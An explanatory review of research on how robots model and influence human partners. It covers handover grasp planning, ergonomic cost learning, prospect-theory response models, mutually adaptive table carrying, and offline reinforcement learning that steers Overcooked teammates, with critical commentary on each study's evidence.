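Psychologists have found that people often plan ahead when they pick things up. *Choosing Actions* (Rosenbaum, Chapman and colleagues, 2013) describes a waiter filling glasses that stood upside down. He took hold of each glass awkwardly, with his thumb pointing down, so that his thumb would point up when he turned the glass over to fill it. Psychologists call this the end-state comfort effect, and first tested it in the laboratory by asking students to pick up a wooden rod and place one end in a target.

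The effect can be strong. In *Corrections in Grasp Posture in Response to Modifications of Action Goals*, people chose a first grasp that led to a comfortable finish in 98% of trials where the experimenters didn't disturb the task.

If people planned ahead this reliably in handovers, pose B would be the worse choice. A person who plans ahead has a total cost of 5 in pose A and 6 in pose B, while a greedy person has 9 in pose A and 6 in pose B. If a share $m$ of people are greedy, the average total cost is $5 + 4m$ for pose A and 6 for pose B, so pose A is better when fewer than a quarter of people are greedy. If 2% were greedy, pose A would average 5.08.

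The laboratory tasks may make planning unusually easy, since each involves a short movement with a simple object and a clear target. Someone taking a tool from a robot arm also has to watch the arm, and may not have decided where the tool will go next. Dragan reports that the robot in the handover study guided people towards better grasps, which would have been difficult if they had all been planning ahead already. But Dragan gives no overall figure for the improvement, so the report doesn't show how common greedy choices are. A robot could gather some evidence by tracking how often a person has to change grip after a handover.

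### Help that leaves the choice open

The person can take the mug in any way that the pose allows, and can still change their grip afterwards. The robot doesn't push their arm or tell them what to do, and they don't need to know what it is planning. By contrast, *Postural Virtual Fixtures for Ergonomic Physical Interactions with Supernumerary Robotic Bodies* (2026) describes a robot that restricts its user's movement only when their posture is poor.

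Offering a different pose is gentler than restricting movement, but it still steers the person, because the robot decides which grasps are available before the person sees any. Someone who would have taken the harder grasp in pose A never learns that it was possible. The help also depends on the robot correctly predicting what the person will do next. If they want to drink from the mug instead of shelving it, the robot has estimated later discomfort for the wrong task and may treat a sensible preference as an error.

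People steer each other in much the same way. *Hand and Grasp Selection in a Preferential Reaching Task* describes an experiment in which people passed a hammer, a calculator or a stick to a partner. The people passing the object held it so that the partner got a comfortable, usable grip, but only when the partner was going to use it.

Ortenzi, Cini and colleagues (2020), in *The Grasp Strategy of a Robot Passer Influences Performance and Quality*, tested how much this matters when a robot does the passing. Twenty-two people with little or no experience of robots took a drill, a mug, a mustard bottle, scissors and a screwdriver from a robot hand and used each one straight away, for example to give a screw half a turn or cut modelling clay. In half of the 660 trials, the robot used a grasp chosen only for stability. In the other half, it held the object so that the part the person needed was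 free.

People reached for the object equally quickly in both conditions. When the useful part was free, they finished the task significantly sooner and changed their grip less often afterwards. They also rated the robot as more collaborative. The difference was greatest for objects that people can use in only a few ways.

Most of the stability-based grasps the researchers generated covered at least some of the part a person would need, so a robot that considers only stability may often get in the person's way. But the experiment didn't test the greedy model, because a robot that expected people to plan ahead would also leave a screwdriver's handle free, since holding the handle is both comfortable and useful. The two response models differ only when the most comfortable grasp causes trouble later. A direct test would have to use objects for which that happens and compare robots that differ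 only in what they expect the person to do.

More recent handover robots also take account of the next task. *Intent-Handover* describes a robot that works out which part of the object the person will use and keeps its gripper off that part. In a study with 30 people, this increased trust. Avoiding collisions between the person's hand and the gripper made people feel safer, and they were most comfortable when the robot did both. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026) tests a legged robot with an arm. Twelve people drank, scooped, hammered, painted or drove a screw immediately after each handover, so that the researchers could judge whether the object had arrived ready to use.

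Success in simulation is a poor substitute for such tests. *R2HandoverSim* (2026) compared four handover methods in simulation and with 30 people. The method with the second-highest success rate in simulation, 66.2%, got the lowest ratings for comfort and perceived safety. Another method succeeded in only 59.6% of simulated handovers, but people rated it second. A robot that optimised only for completed handovers would choose the one of these two methods that people rated lower.

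### Learning what one person finds comfortable

The robot needs numbers for discomfort before it can compare poses. Designers have usually written down a plausible formula, but people differ in strength and flexibility, and an injury can make an ordinary movement painful. Bestick, Pandya and colleagues, in *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, had a robot learn each person's costs from how they took objects. They use this formula for the discomfort of an arm posture $q$:

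$$C(q) = \sum_j w_j\,(q_j - q_j^*)^2$$

Here $q_j$ is the angle of joint $j$, $q_j^*$ is the angle at which that joint is most comfortable, and $w_j$ is how much the person minds moving away from it. A person with a stiff wrist would have a large $w_j$ for the wrist. The robot has to estimate these values, so it keeps a large set of guesses and gives more weight to those that best fit what the person does.

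A robot can learn about a person's costs from how they take an object. The pose in which it holds the object determines which arm postures are possible, and the person chooses one. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that twisting the wrist costs a certain person 1 or 3, and knows that raising the elbow costs them 2. It holds out a mug that they can take either way, and they raise their elbow. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that twisting costs them 3 rises from 50% to 73%, and a second raised elbow increases it to 88%. If they could have reached the mug only by raising their elbow, the robot would have learned nothing from their doing so.

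Bestick and colleagues compared two ways to choose the pose. The passive robot always offers the pose it currently estimates is most comfortable, and learns from whatever the person does. The active robot offers the pose from which it expects to learn the most, using the same measure of uncertainty as the car that nudges towards other drivers.

In simulation, the active robot learned faster but caused more discomfort while learning. The passive robot sometimes failed to learn how much a person minded moving each joint, even after many handovers, because it kept offering poses it already estimated were comfortable and so got little evidence about others. The robot could also learn more from some objects than from others. Bicycle handlebars have two grips that are far apart, and reaching for each requires a very different arm posture. A bicycle lock is compact, so the possible postures are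 all similar.

Five people then took handlebars and locks from a real robot. Each had five training handovers with the active method, five with the passive one, and 16 more that tested how well the robot predicted their choices. The active method predicted better after one or two training handovers, but the passive method then caught up. During training, the robot offered only the handlebars with the active method and only the lock with the passive one.

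Four of the five people preferred the passive robot, although on average they rated the two as equally easy to work with physically. Five people is very little evidence, and in the procedure the paper describes, the active robot came first, so people may have preferred the passive one partly because they had got used to the task. The robot also couldn't measure arm postures accurately, so it recorded which grip the person took and inferred the rest from an existing model of the arm.

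The learning method has another weakness if people plan ahead, because it assumes that someone chooses a posture for its comfort at that moment. If the robot had watched Rosenbaum's waiter, it would have concluded that he liked holding his thumb down. It might then have offered him objects in the position he finds awkward. To avoid this, the robot would need to know what he was going to do next and consider the later discomfort he was avoiding when it interpreted his choice.

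Learning individual costs is most useful for people whose bodies differ from the average. *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments* (2025) fits the handover to the joints a person can move. The researchers imitated one impairment by fixing a rigid link across the wrist, and compared their method with one that only minimises how far the hand travels. With the shortest-distance method, the one participant whose movements they report in detail reached out too far, had to pull back, and bent the blocked wrist slightly. In a questionnaire, participants said the adapted handovers made it easier to adopt a comfortable posture and reduced the need to compensate with other movements.

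### When the easiest handover is the same every time

Even if a robot knew a person's costs perfectly, it would still have to decide how to add them up across handovers. A factory robot may hand over hundreds of packages in a shift. If it minimises the discomfort of each handover separately, it will tend to offer every package in the same place, and the worker will repeat the same movement all day.

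In *Imposing Motion Variability for Ergonomic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), Zolotas, Luo and colleagues argue that this could do harm, because repetitive movement is a major risk factor for muscle and joint disorders. They call a robot "overassistive" if it keeps choosing whatever helps most with the immediate task. They also worry that such help makes workers complacent and less skilled, though their experiment was about posture.

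Sixteen people aged 20 to 34 took 6.8-kilogram packages from a robot arm and carried them about four metres. Each person did 39 handovers in each of two modes, taking about eight minutes per mode. In the assistive mode, the robot placed the next package to bring the person's centre of mass towards the middle of the area beneath and between their feet. In the stimulating mode, it picked a corner of this area at random and placed the package so that the person's centre of mass would briefly move outside the area.

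The researchers scored posture with the Rapid Entire Body Assessment (REBA), a standard scale on which higher scores mean more risk of injury, and counted scores above 7 as high risk. Before the main test, participants did seven practice handovers at one fixed point.

| Mode | Average REBA score | Share of time at high risk | Speed of centre of mass | Largest turn of the torso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
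| Practice, fixed point | 5.06 | 9.02% | not reported | not reported |
| Assistive | 5.51 | 13.86% | 0.34 m/s | 63.5° |
| Stimulating | 5.25 | 8.87% | 0.90 m/s | 68.7° |

People moved more in the stimulating mode, yet their posture scores were significantly better than in the assistive mode. Their balance did not differ significantly, and their movements were jerkier. Nine people said they felt more alert in the stimulating mode, compared with three in the assistive mode. Seven preferred the assistive mode, six the stimulating mode and three neither. Some found the stimulating robot inconsistent or hard to predict, which is a disadvantage when someone has to take a heavy package from it.

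The practice scores make it hard to attribute the improvement to variety. Practice had the least varied handovers and the best average score. The comparison isn't fair to the other modes, because people were fresh during practice and did only seven handovers, but it leaves open the possibility that the assistive mode simply chose poor places for the packages. That mode was designed to steady the person's centre of mass, not to minimise the REBA score that the researchers later used to judge it. A robot that minimised REBA at every handover might have scored better than both modes.

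The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that steadying someone's body can worsen their posture than that random variation improves it. Eight minutes with each mode was also too short to show whether variety prevents injuries. Zolotas and colleagues say researchers need to study workers for longer, and suggest measuring accumulated wear instead of averaging a score that describes one moment.

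### Counting strain that builds up

The case for variety doesn't depend on that experiment alone. Suppose that taking a package in one way puts 2 units of strain on the shoulder, and taking it in another way puts 3 units on the back. A robot that minimises the strain of each handover will always load the shoulder. That is right if harm is proportional to total strain, since ten such handovers add up to 20 units and any mixture adds up to more. But harm may grow faster than strain does when the same part of the body takes all of it. One simple way to express this is to square each part's total:

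$$J = \sum_k \Big(\sum_i s_{k,i}\Big)^2$$

Here $s_{k,i}$ is the strain on body part $k$ during handover $i$. Ten handovers that load the shoulder have a cost of $20^2 = 400$, while seven that load the shoulder and three that load the back have a cost of $14^2 + 9^2 = 277$. The square is only an assumption, but any cost that rises steeply enough will favour some variety. Under such a cost, a robot that always offers the easiest handover is itself making a greedy choice. The robot has no reason to vary the handovers at random, because it can calculate which part of the body needs a rest.

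Some systems already keep such a record. The review *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes one that calculates a worker's wear from their posture and how long they hold it. When the wear passes a safe limit, the system gives tasks to the robot until the worker has recovered. Another system keeps a separate fatigue estimate for each of six joints and looks for tasks that mainly load the less tired ones. Both depend on estimates of how quickly a person tires and recovers, which are harder to check than a posture at a single moment.

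Other recent work still treats less movement as better. In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Painting Combining Preference-Based Optimization and Dynamic Motion Primitives* (2026), a robot repositions the part that a person is painting so that they don't have to reach as far. This reduced the sideways spread of people's hand positions by 29% to 73%, which the researchers count as less effort. That is probably true for a single session, but a worker who did this all day would also use a smaller range of movement.

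Bibbo, Corvini and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-Robot Collaboration Levels on Postural Stability During Working Tasks*, measured both sides of this trade-off. Fourteen men did a simulated cashier's job, moving one-kilogram packages past a scanner for five minutes at a time, with four levels of robot help. Plates under the men's feet tracked the centre of pressure, the point where their weight pressed on the floor. With no help, it strayed an average of 4.2 centimetres from its resting position. When the robot did all the carrying to and from the scanning area, this fell to 1.6 centimetres. The variation between repetitions also fell, from 0.85 to 0.34 centimetres.

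Bibbo and colleagues interpret the smaller movements as a sign of better balance and lower risk, but warn that the loss of variation could cause discomfort or injury over time. They suggest a middle level of help, such as a robot that brings each package when the worker touches it. The robot's slowness may explain part of the result. The men handled about 15 packages a minute on their own but only four with full help, when they spent part of the time waiting.

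Robot help doesn't always make people stand more steadily. In *Dynamic Balance Control and Postural Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, de Nobile, Bibbo and colleagues (2026) had 14 men turn knobs and levers on a wooden beam while either holding it themselves or letting a robot take its weight. With the robot, their average sway rose from 1.7 to about 2.4 centimetres. The increase was similar whether the robot could move freely or only horizontally. The researchers say the extra sway could mean either impaired balance or adaptation to the robot.

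Larger body movements therefore count as a benefit in the stimulating-handover study, as a risk in the cashier study, and as possibly either in the study with the beam. A designer who wants to include body movement in a cost function doesn't yet know whether to reward or penalize it. Zolotas and colleagues cite a six-month study of butchers that is similarly ambiguous. Experienced butchers varied their movements more than novices did, which suggests that variety protects people. But the novices' movements also became more varied when they had lasting neck and shoulder pain, so some of the variety may have been a way of coping with an existing injury.

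## Steering people who misjudge risk, keep to a worse plan or lack information

A robot can plan a handover to account for a person's mistake of taking whichever grip feels best at that moment. People who think ahead can still choose badly because they misjudge a risk, keep to a worse plan, or lack information that the robot has. Each of these causes requires a different model of how the person will respond to the robot.

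### Putting prospect theory into the response model

The noisily rational model always gives the better option at least as high a probability as the worse one. If most people choose the worse option, the model can at best predict an even split, which it does when the rationality constant $\beta$ is zero. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, replaced the model's average reward with a value from cumulative prospect theory.

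The theory changes both the rewards and the probabilities. To the person, a reward $R$ feels like

$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{a} & \text{if } R \ge 0 \\ -\ell\,(-R)^{b} & \text{if } R < 0 \end{cases}$$

When $a$ is below 1, going from $0 to $100 feels like a bigger gain than going from $100 to $200. When $\ell$ is above 1, losses count for more than gains. The person also gives a gain with probability $p$ the weight

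$$w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\big(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c}\big)^{1/c}}$$

When $c$ is below 1, small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little. Losses follow a similar formula with its own exponent. The model multiplies each outcome's subjective value by its weight and uses the sum where the noisily rational model uses the average reward.

In an example from the paper, someone chooses between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The calculation below uses illustrative values of $a = 0.88$ and $c = 0.61$.

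| | $100 for certain | 80% chance of $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 100 | 104 |
| What the payout feels like, $v(R)$ | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Weight, $w(p)$ | 1 | 0.607 |
| Value to the person | 57.5 | 44.0 |

The gamble pays $4 more on average than the certain $100, but this person values it less. With $\beta = 0.1$, the noisily rational model gives a 60% chance that they will gamble, while the prospect-theory model gives a 21% chance.

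### A yellow light and a tower of cups

Kwon and colleagues first tested the model with a survey. Thirty people on Mechanical Turk imagined approaching a yellow light on their way to return a rental car. If they ran a red light they would get a $500 ticket, and if they stopped they would pay a fine for returning the car late. The chance of the light turning red was either 5% or 95%. Some questions stated this chance, some described what had happened to 380 earlier cars, and some gave no figure. People answered with and without an eight-second time limit.

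In every condition, most people said they would stop. Stopping was the better choice when the light had a 95% chance of turning red, but the worse one when the chance was 5%. Both models described people's choices equally well in the 95% case, but the prospect-theory model did much better in the 5% case. Its fitted values implied that people overestimated both the chance of a red light and the cost of running one.

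In a follow-up simulation, the researchers kept the chance of a red light at 95% and made some drivers accelerate anyway. The prospect-theory model again did better when drivers chose the worse option, so its advantage doesn't depend on people being cautious. Predicting recklessness matters more for safety than predicting caution, because a robot car waiting to turn left across traffic may turn into an oncoming driver's path if it wrongly predicts that the driver will stop.

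Modelling risk mattered mainly when the two options had similar average rewards. When one option was far better, people chose it 93% of the time, so a simpler model would have predicted most of their choices.

The prospect-theory model's better fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team tested both models on the same choices they had used to fit them. That model also has several more adjustable parameters and can reproduce almost any split between two options. The only penalties in the survey were fines and tickets, but someone might also stop at a red light because running it is illegal or could hurt somebody. A robot that treated this as misjudging risk would try to correct a driver who was being sensible.

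In the second task, a person and a real robot arm stacked five cups into one of two towers. The stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. The unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Most of the 50 people surveyed online preferred the stable tower.

Ten people then built towers with the robot in a laboratory. They had ten practice rounds, then one round with each response model. The noisily rational robot predicted that they would build the unstable tower, but they built the stable one in 75% of trials, so the robot often reached for the cup they wanted. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished significantly sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also felt they had worked more efficiently and slightly preferred this robot, although the preference fell just short of statistical significance.

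This is a better test than the surveys because the robot had to act on its prediction. But a robot that always expected the stable tower would have done just as well. Prospect theory is more useful if parameters fitted to one situation also predict choices in another, which they don't always do. The illustrative parameters that explain the $100 choice give the unstable tower a value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, so they wrongly predict the unstable tower.

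The best evidence that fitted values carry over to another task comes from a smaller experiment in the paper's appendix. Seventeen people each played two maze games under time pressure, and the team fitted the models to one game and tested them on the other. The prospect-theory model predicted the second game significantly better. Twelve of the 17 gave up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Fifteen of the 17 took a safe 0.9 points over a path that was worth 1.6 on average but carried a 5% chance of losing 10. The theory can explain both choices, because with the illustrative values it treats a 5% chance of a gain as if it were 13%, and it can also overweight small chances of a loss.

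Kwon and colleagues' robot predicted that people would make the worse choice and helped them carry it out, without trying to change their minds. A robot could instead use the same model to work out what would change the choice. In the money example, gambling is better on average once the chance of winning exceeds 77%, but the model predicts that the person will prefer the gamble only above about 95%. If a robot steadied a tower of cups just enough to make it the better bet, people might therefore still avoid it. The robot has to know the rewards and probabilities the person faces to do this calculation, and Kwon and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of their method.

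### Estimating whether someone will change their plan

People can also settle on a way of doing the task and expect the robot to go along with it, even when they haven't misjudged the odds. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, use the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The robot can walk facing the door, which gives its sensor a clear view of the exit, or facing away from it. The person doesn't know about the sensor and may prefer the robot to face away.

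Their model describes the person by an adaptability $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the selfishness factor). When the person sees that the robot is following a different plan, they switch to the robot's plan at the next step with probability $\alpha$ and keep their own with probability $1-\alpha$. The robot doesn't know $\alpha$ in advance. It starts by treating the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, and updates these probabilities after each step with Bayes' rule:

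$$P(\alpha \mid \text{kept own plan}) \propto (1-\alpha)\,P(\alpha), \qquad P(\alpha \mid \text{switched}) \propto \alpha\,P(\alpha)$$

The robot uses this estimate to decide whether to insist. Suppose the reward is 10 for finishing the robot's way, 6 for finishing the person's way, and −1 for each step in which they turn the table in opposite directions. These numbers are invented. If the person switches with probability $q$, insisting for one more step gains 4 with probability $q$ and loses 1 otherwise.

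| What the person has done since seeing the robot's plan | Estimated chance that they switch next | Average gain from insisting once more |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 1.50 |
| Kept their own plan once | 25% | 0.25 |
| Kept their own plan twice | 17% | −0.17 |

This robot insists at first and gives way after two refusals. With someone who switches at once, it never has to give way. The full method solves a planning problem in which $\alpha$ is the hidden part of the state, so it also takes into account what the robot can learn by disagreeing. If disagreeing does less harm at some stage of a task, the robot may disagree then to find out how adaptable someone is.

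The researchers wanted the robot to yield because earlier studies suggested that people lose trust in a robot that always insists, and may then stop using it. But the robot's reward has no term for trust. It depends only on which way round the table ends up and how soon. The robot yields to stubborn people because the table won't move otherwise, and the researchers then measured whether yielding also preserved trust.

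### Carrying a table with an adaptable robot

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) reports an online experiment with 69 people and several follow-ups. Participants watched videos of the robot HERB and clicked buttons to choose which way to turn a table with it. If they and the robot chose different directions, the table stayed still. To make the worse plan attractive, the experimenters started with the table turned slightly towards it. They kept only the participants who preferred that plan.

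Each person worked with one of three robots. The fixed robot always turned the table the better way. The mutually adaptive robot used the model above. The cross-trained robot swapped roles with the person for a round and learned their preferences from what they showed it.

With the adaptive robot, 57% of people (13 of 23) changed to the better plan, compared with 26% (6 of 23) with the cross-trained one ($p = 0.036$). Everyone changed with the fixed robot, because there was no other way to finish. If only the outcome of the task mattered, the fixed robot would be the best of the three, as long as nobody quit before the table was moved.

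The trust results are less certain. People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one, but the difference was only just significant ($p = 0.048$), and their satisfaction did not differ significantly. A fifth of those who worked with the fixed robot made negative comments about it, and one called it "stubborn". People rated the adaptive robot no worse than the cross-trained robot for trustworthiness, quality of its actions and quality of collaboration.

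A robot can misjudge how adaptable people are if its model includes too little history. In a pilot with 30 people, the model assumed that people reacted only to the robot's last action. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching plans, like two pedestrians stepping aside in the same direction. When someone went back to their original plan, the robot inferred that they were copying its last action and classified them as adaptable. The researchers therefore had the model include the last three steps in the main experiment.

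None of the robots explained why facing the door was better. The people who changed their plan followed the robot's lead without knowing its reason, and some wrongly guessed that it couldn't move backwards. A short explanation might have persuaded more people to change, but the experiment didn't test this.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to robots that a person partly controls. The robot sometimes guides the person against their preference.

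### People learn that the robot will give way

Yielding to people may preserve their trust without making them more open to the robot's plan. Nikolaidis and colleagues had 43 people do the table task in two parts, and reset the robot's estimate of their adaptability in between. Trust in the robot rose significantly among people who had refused to change in the first part. Only 13% of these people switched in the second part, although the researchers had expected the added trust to make them more willing to follow the robot. Their confidence in their own ability had also risen, since their way had worked. People were more likely to adapt in the first part if they began with high trust in the robot and low confidence in themselves.

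In another experiment, 58 people carried the table with a robot and then passed a robot in a corridor, where either the person or the robot had to change sides. Of those who had refused to adapt to the robot in the first task, 79% refused again. Many had learned from the first task that the robot would eventually move, and one wrote that it "would change if I stood my ground". Of those who had adapted the first time, only half did so again. Behaviour in the first task only weakly predicted behaviour in the second, and some people just thought they should walk on the right.

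The corridor task measures people's willingness to give way more than their willingness to accept a better plan, because the experimenters always had the robot prefer the same side as the person. But it shows a problem for any robot that yields after a fixed amount of resistance. The model treats adaptability as a trait for the robot to discover, whereas people's behaviour suggests that it depends partly on what the robot did last time, so a person may be less adaptable after the robot has given way.

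### Influence before the person becomes stubborn

Insisting can also make people less adaptable during the task. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025) build this effect into their model of a robot and a person carrying an object past obstacles. Several routes lead to the target, some shorter and some with wider gaps between obstacles. The robot scores a route by its length and collision risk. The modelled person uses the same two quantities but misperceives them, for example by overestimating small risks.

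The person's stubbornness $\phi$ grows during the task:

$$\phi(k) = \phi(0)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{g(k)}{\eta}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the time step and $\eta$ is the person's tolerance. The discomfort $g$ starts at zero and increases at each step by the probability that the person wants a different route from the one the team is taking. The robot leads while $\phi$ is at most 1, and gives more weight to the person's view of the routes as $\phi$ rises. Once $\phi$ exceeds 1, the person takes over for the rest of the task.

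For example, suppose stubbornness starts at 0.5 and the robot estimates a 50% chance that the person wants another route. Someone with a tolerance of 5 takes over after 7 steps, and someone with a tolerance of 15 takes over after 21. The robot has to influence the person before then.

The robot makes its own route shorter relative to the alternatives by moving the team towards it. In one simulated layout, the robot's best route differs from the one the person prefers at the start. A person with low tolerance takes over early and follows their own route. People with medium or high tolerance take over later, at steps 42 and 66. By then the robot has brought them to a point where its route is the best one even by their own distorted judgement, so they freely choose it.

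All of these influence results come from simulation. The study's twenty participants only looked at images and videos. They divided 100% among four routes in each of four layouts, and the researchers fitted one model parameter to the answers for three of the layouts. For the fourth, the model predicted a split of 4%, 18%, 46% and 32%, and the participants' average was 8%, 15%, 41% and 36%. Participants also watched videos of a robot leading and said when they would stop following it, which gave a tolerance for each person. The researchers used three representative tolerances in the simulations.

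| Simulated person | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 | Layout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tolerance ($\eta = 5$) | −0.7% | −3.5% | −1.0% | −2.9% |
| Medium tolerance ($\eta = 10.5$) | −1.2% | −3.8% | −4.8% | −22.5% |
| High tolerance ($\eta = 15$) | −9.5% | −19.2% | −6.2% | −22.5% |

The figures are changes in cost compared with having the person lead throughout. The cost is the robot's measure of distance and risk and doesn't include the person's discomfort, so it is unsurprising that it generally fell more when the robot led for longer. A robot that always led might have scored even better, but Mahmud and colleagues don't report that comparison. A physical test would be needed to check whether people holding one end of a heavy object lose patience as the formula predicts.

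### Building an influence strategy from recorded games

Sometimes a person acts sensibly on what they know, but the robot knows more. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, so no physical robot took part. A person controlled one cook and a learned program controlled another in the same kitchen. The cooks had to put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it.

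The researchers didn't write a response model by hand, because people's mistakes have too many causes to list. They also didn't let the program learn by trying things out on people, which could be unsafe outside a game. Instead, they used offline reinforcement learning, which learns entirely from a fixed set of recordings. The program estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$:

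$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The recordings include people's reactions, which affect the next situation, so the program doesn't need a separate formula for what the partner wants.

This update lets the program combine pieces of different games. Suppose that in one recorded game, a player picks up a plate by mistake, puts it down on a counter and gains nothing. In another, a player notices a plate nearby, picks it up and delivers a soup. Nobody in either game was trying to influence anyone. Suppose also that a delivery by the partner is worth 40, and loses 10% of its value for each step it lies in the future. If a plate beside the partner leads to a delivery three steps later, that situation is worth 29.2. Putting the plate there takes one more step, so that action is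 worth 26.2, even though the only player who did it in the recordings gained nothing. The program can therefore learn to leave a plate next to its partner to get them to deliver the soup.

A program that learns only from recordings can easily overestimate actions missing from them, because it never tries those actions and corrects its estimates. Hong and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty that lowers the estimated values of actions people didn't take. The program can therefore combine steps close to those people took into new sequences.

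### The first experiment: a plate left on the counter

The researchers recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps each between pairs of people playing under the normal rules. They recorded five more games of the same length in which one player earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters and the other didn't know about the reward. These five games contained many badly coordinated moves, but they also showed how people react when things appear on the counter beside them.

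The program then had to play for rewards that the recorded players hadn't been pursuing. In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes. The researchers recalculated the rewards in the old recordings under these new rules and trained the program on the relabelled recordings.

They compared it with three other programs:

- one that copied the recorded players
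- one that copied only the ten highest-scoring games
- one that trained in a simulator alongside a population of other programs, a method called fictitious co-play

Ten people together played 30 games of 400 steps with each program in each kitchen. Hong and colleagues report that offline reinforcement learning earned more on average than all three alternatives, under both the normal rules and the new ones. The programs that copied people couldn't do much better than the people they copied. The simulator-trained program did poorly when its partner played in ways that its training partners hadn't.

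In one game, the program put a plate near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped the onion they were carrying, picked up the plate and served the soup. The researchers checked the recordings and found the parts of this sequence, but never the whole sequence.

They also found that teams earned much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, and took this as a sign that coordination was improving. This is weak evidence, because a game begins with no soup in the pot, so even a team that never improved would earn little at the start.

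### Adding a code for the partner's strategy

A plate on the counter prompts a single action from the partner. To change what the partner does for the rest of the game, the program has to track their strategy and detect when it changes. In the second experiment, Hong and colleagues therefore added a learned code $z$, a list of eight numbers that summarises the partner's current strategy.

One neural network, $f$, computes the code from the last four situations $h$. A second network, $d$, tries to predict the partner's next action $a_H$ from the code alone. The researchers trained both together:

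$$\max_{f,d}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log d(a_H \mid z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(z \mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)\big]$$

The first term rewards codes that predict the partner well. The second penalises sudden changes from the previous step's code, $p_0$. Nobody has to label the recordings with the players' strategies. The program then learns values $Q(s,a,z)$, so it can choose different actions in the same kitchen depending on how its partner is playing.

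For this experiment the researchers used two more open kitchens, in which players can block each other's way. A soup made only of tomatoes earned double. They recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps in each kitchen. One player knew about the bonus, and the other knew only that they were missing some information. This setup encouraged the informed player to try to influence the other, though pairs often coordinated badly.

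The same ten people played with the new program and four others, again for 30 games of 400 steps.

| Program | Information about the partner | Reward with people |
|---|---|---|
| Copies recorded players | Current situation only | Much lower than the two below that use history |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Current situation only | Much lower than the two below that use history |
| Offline reinforcement learning with memory | Recent situations | Second to the learned code |
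| Offline reinforcement learning with learned code | Code computed from recent situations | Highest |
| Adapted version of an earlier method, LILI | Its own learned code | Well below the learned code |

The version with memory had the same information as the version with the code, so the extra training to predict the partner seems to have helped. LILI also learns a code, but it was designed for partners who change strategy only between games.

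In one game, the program blocked its partner whenever they headed for the onions. Once they turned to the tomatoes, it went back to its own work, since blocking for longer would have wasted time.

To check whether the learned program scored well by influencing its partner or just by cooking better, the researchers paired every program with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, whatever the other player did. All the programs then earned about the same, so the learned program's advantage depended on having a partner who could respond.

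This rules out the explanation that the program just cooks better. It doesn't fully establish that people changed their strategy, because a program that predicts people well might also avoid getting in their way while they carry on as before. Counting how often each person chose tomatoes early and late in the game would be a more direct test. The games were also short, and the influence might not last, since drivers in the study by Sagheb and colleagues gave way less over repeated encounters. But the car in that study worked against the drivers' score, and people may tolerate influence for longer when it raises a score they share.

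### When the robot knows about a bonus and the person doesn't

In these games, a person who cooked onions was following the normal rules correctly. Onion soup was the worse choice only because the experimenters had added a bonus, which they told the program about. The experimenters therefore set the standard for which choice was better, and the program had no uncertainty about that standard. Hong and colleagues warn that the same methods would steer people towards worse results if the program's objective were wrong. They say a crucial next step is to give such programs proper uncertainty about their objectives.

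If a person lacks a fact, the robot can also tell them. Saying that tomato soup is worth double would probably have worked faster than blocking the way to the onions, and would have let the person decide how to respond. Learned influence is more useful when the robot can't talk, has no time to explain, or has learned that a plan works but can't say why. The program couldn't speak in any condition of the experiment, so the results don't show how much influence adds to an explanation.

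### Later work in the same game

Some later programs use a code for the partner's strategy to adapt to people without trying to change them. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports a study of 119 people in which teams scored significantly higher with such a program than with two strong alternatives. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) adds a way to revise the estimate of the partner's type during play.

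Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, go further towards steering. They first train many simulated teams, and reward each player for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. A second program learns to recognise which of these teams the current game most resembles. The final program earns a bonus when play becomes more like that of the better teams:

$$r_{\text{steer}} = \max\big(Q(h_{t+\Delta}) - Q(h_t),\, 0\big), \qquad Q(h_t) = \sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

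In this formula, $Q$ is a score for the whole team's recent play $h_t$, $p_t(m)$ is how strongly that play resembles team $m$, and $S(m)$ is how well team $m$ performed, from 0 to 1. Suppose two reference teams have performance scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If the current team's play goes from 20% like the better team to 60% like it, $Q$ rises from 0.42 to 0.66 and the bonus is 0.24.

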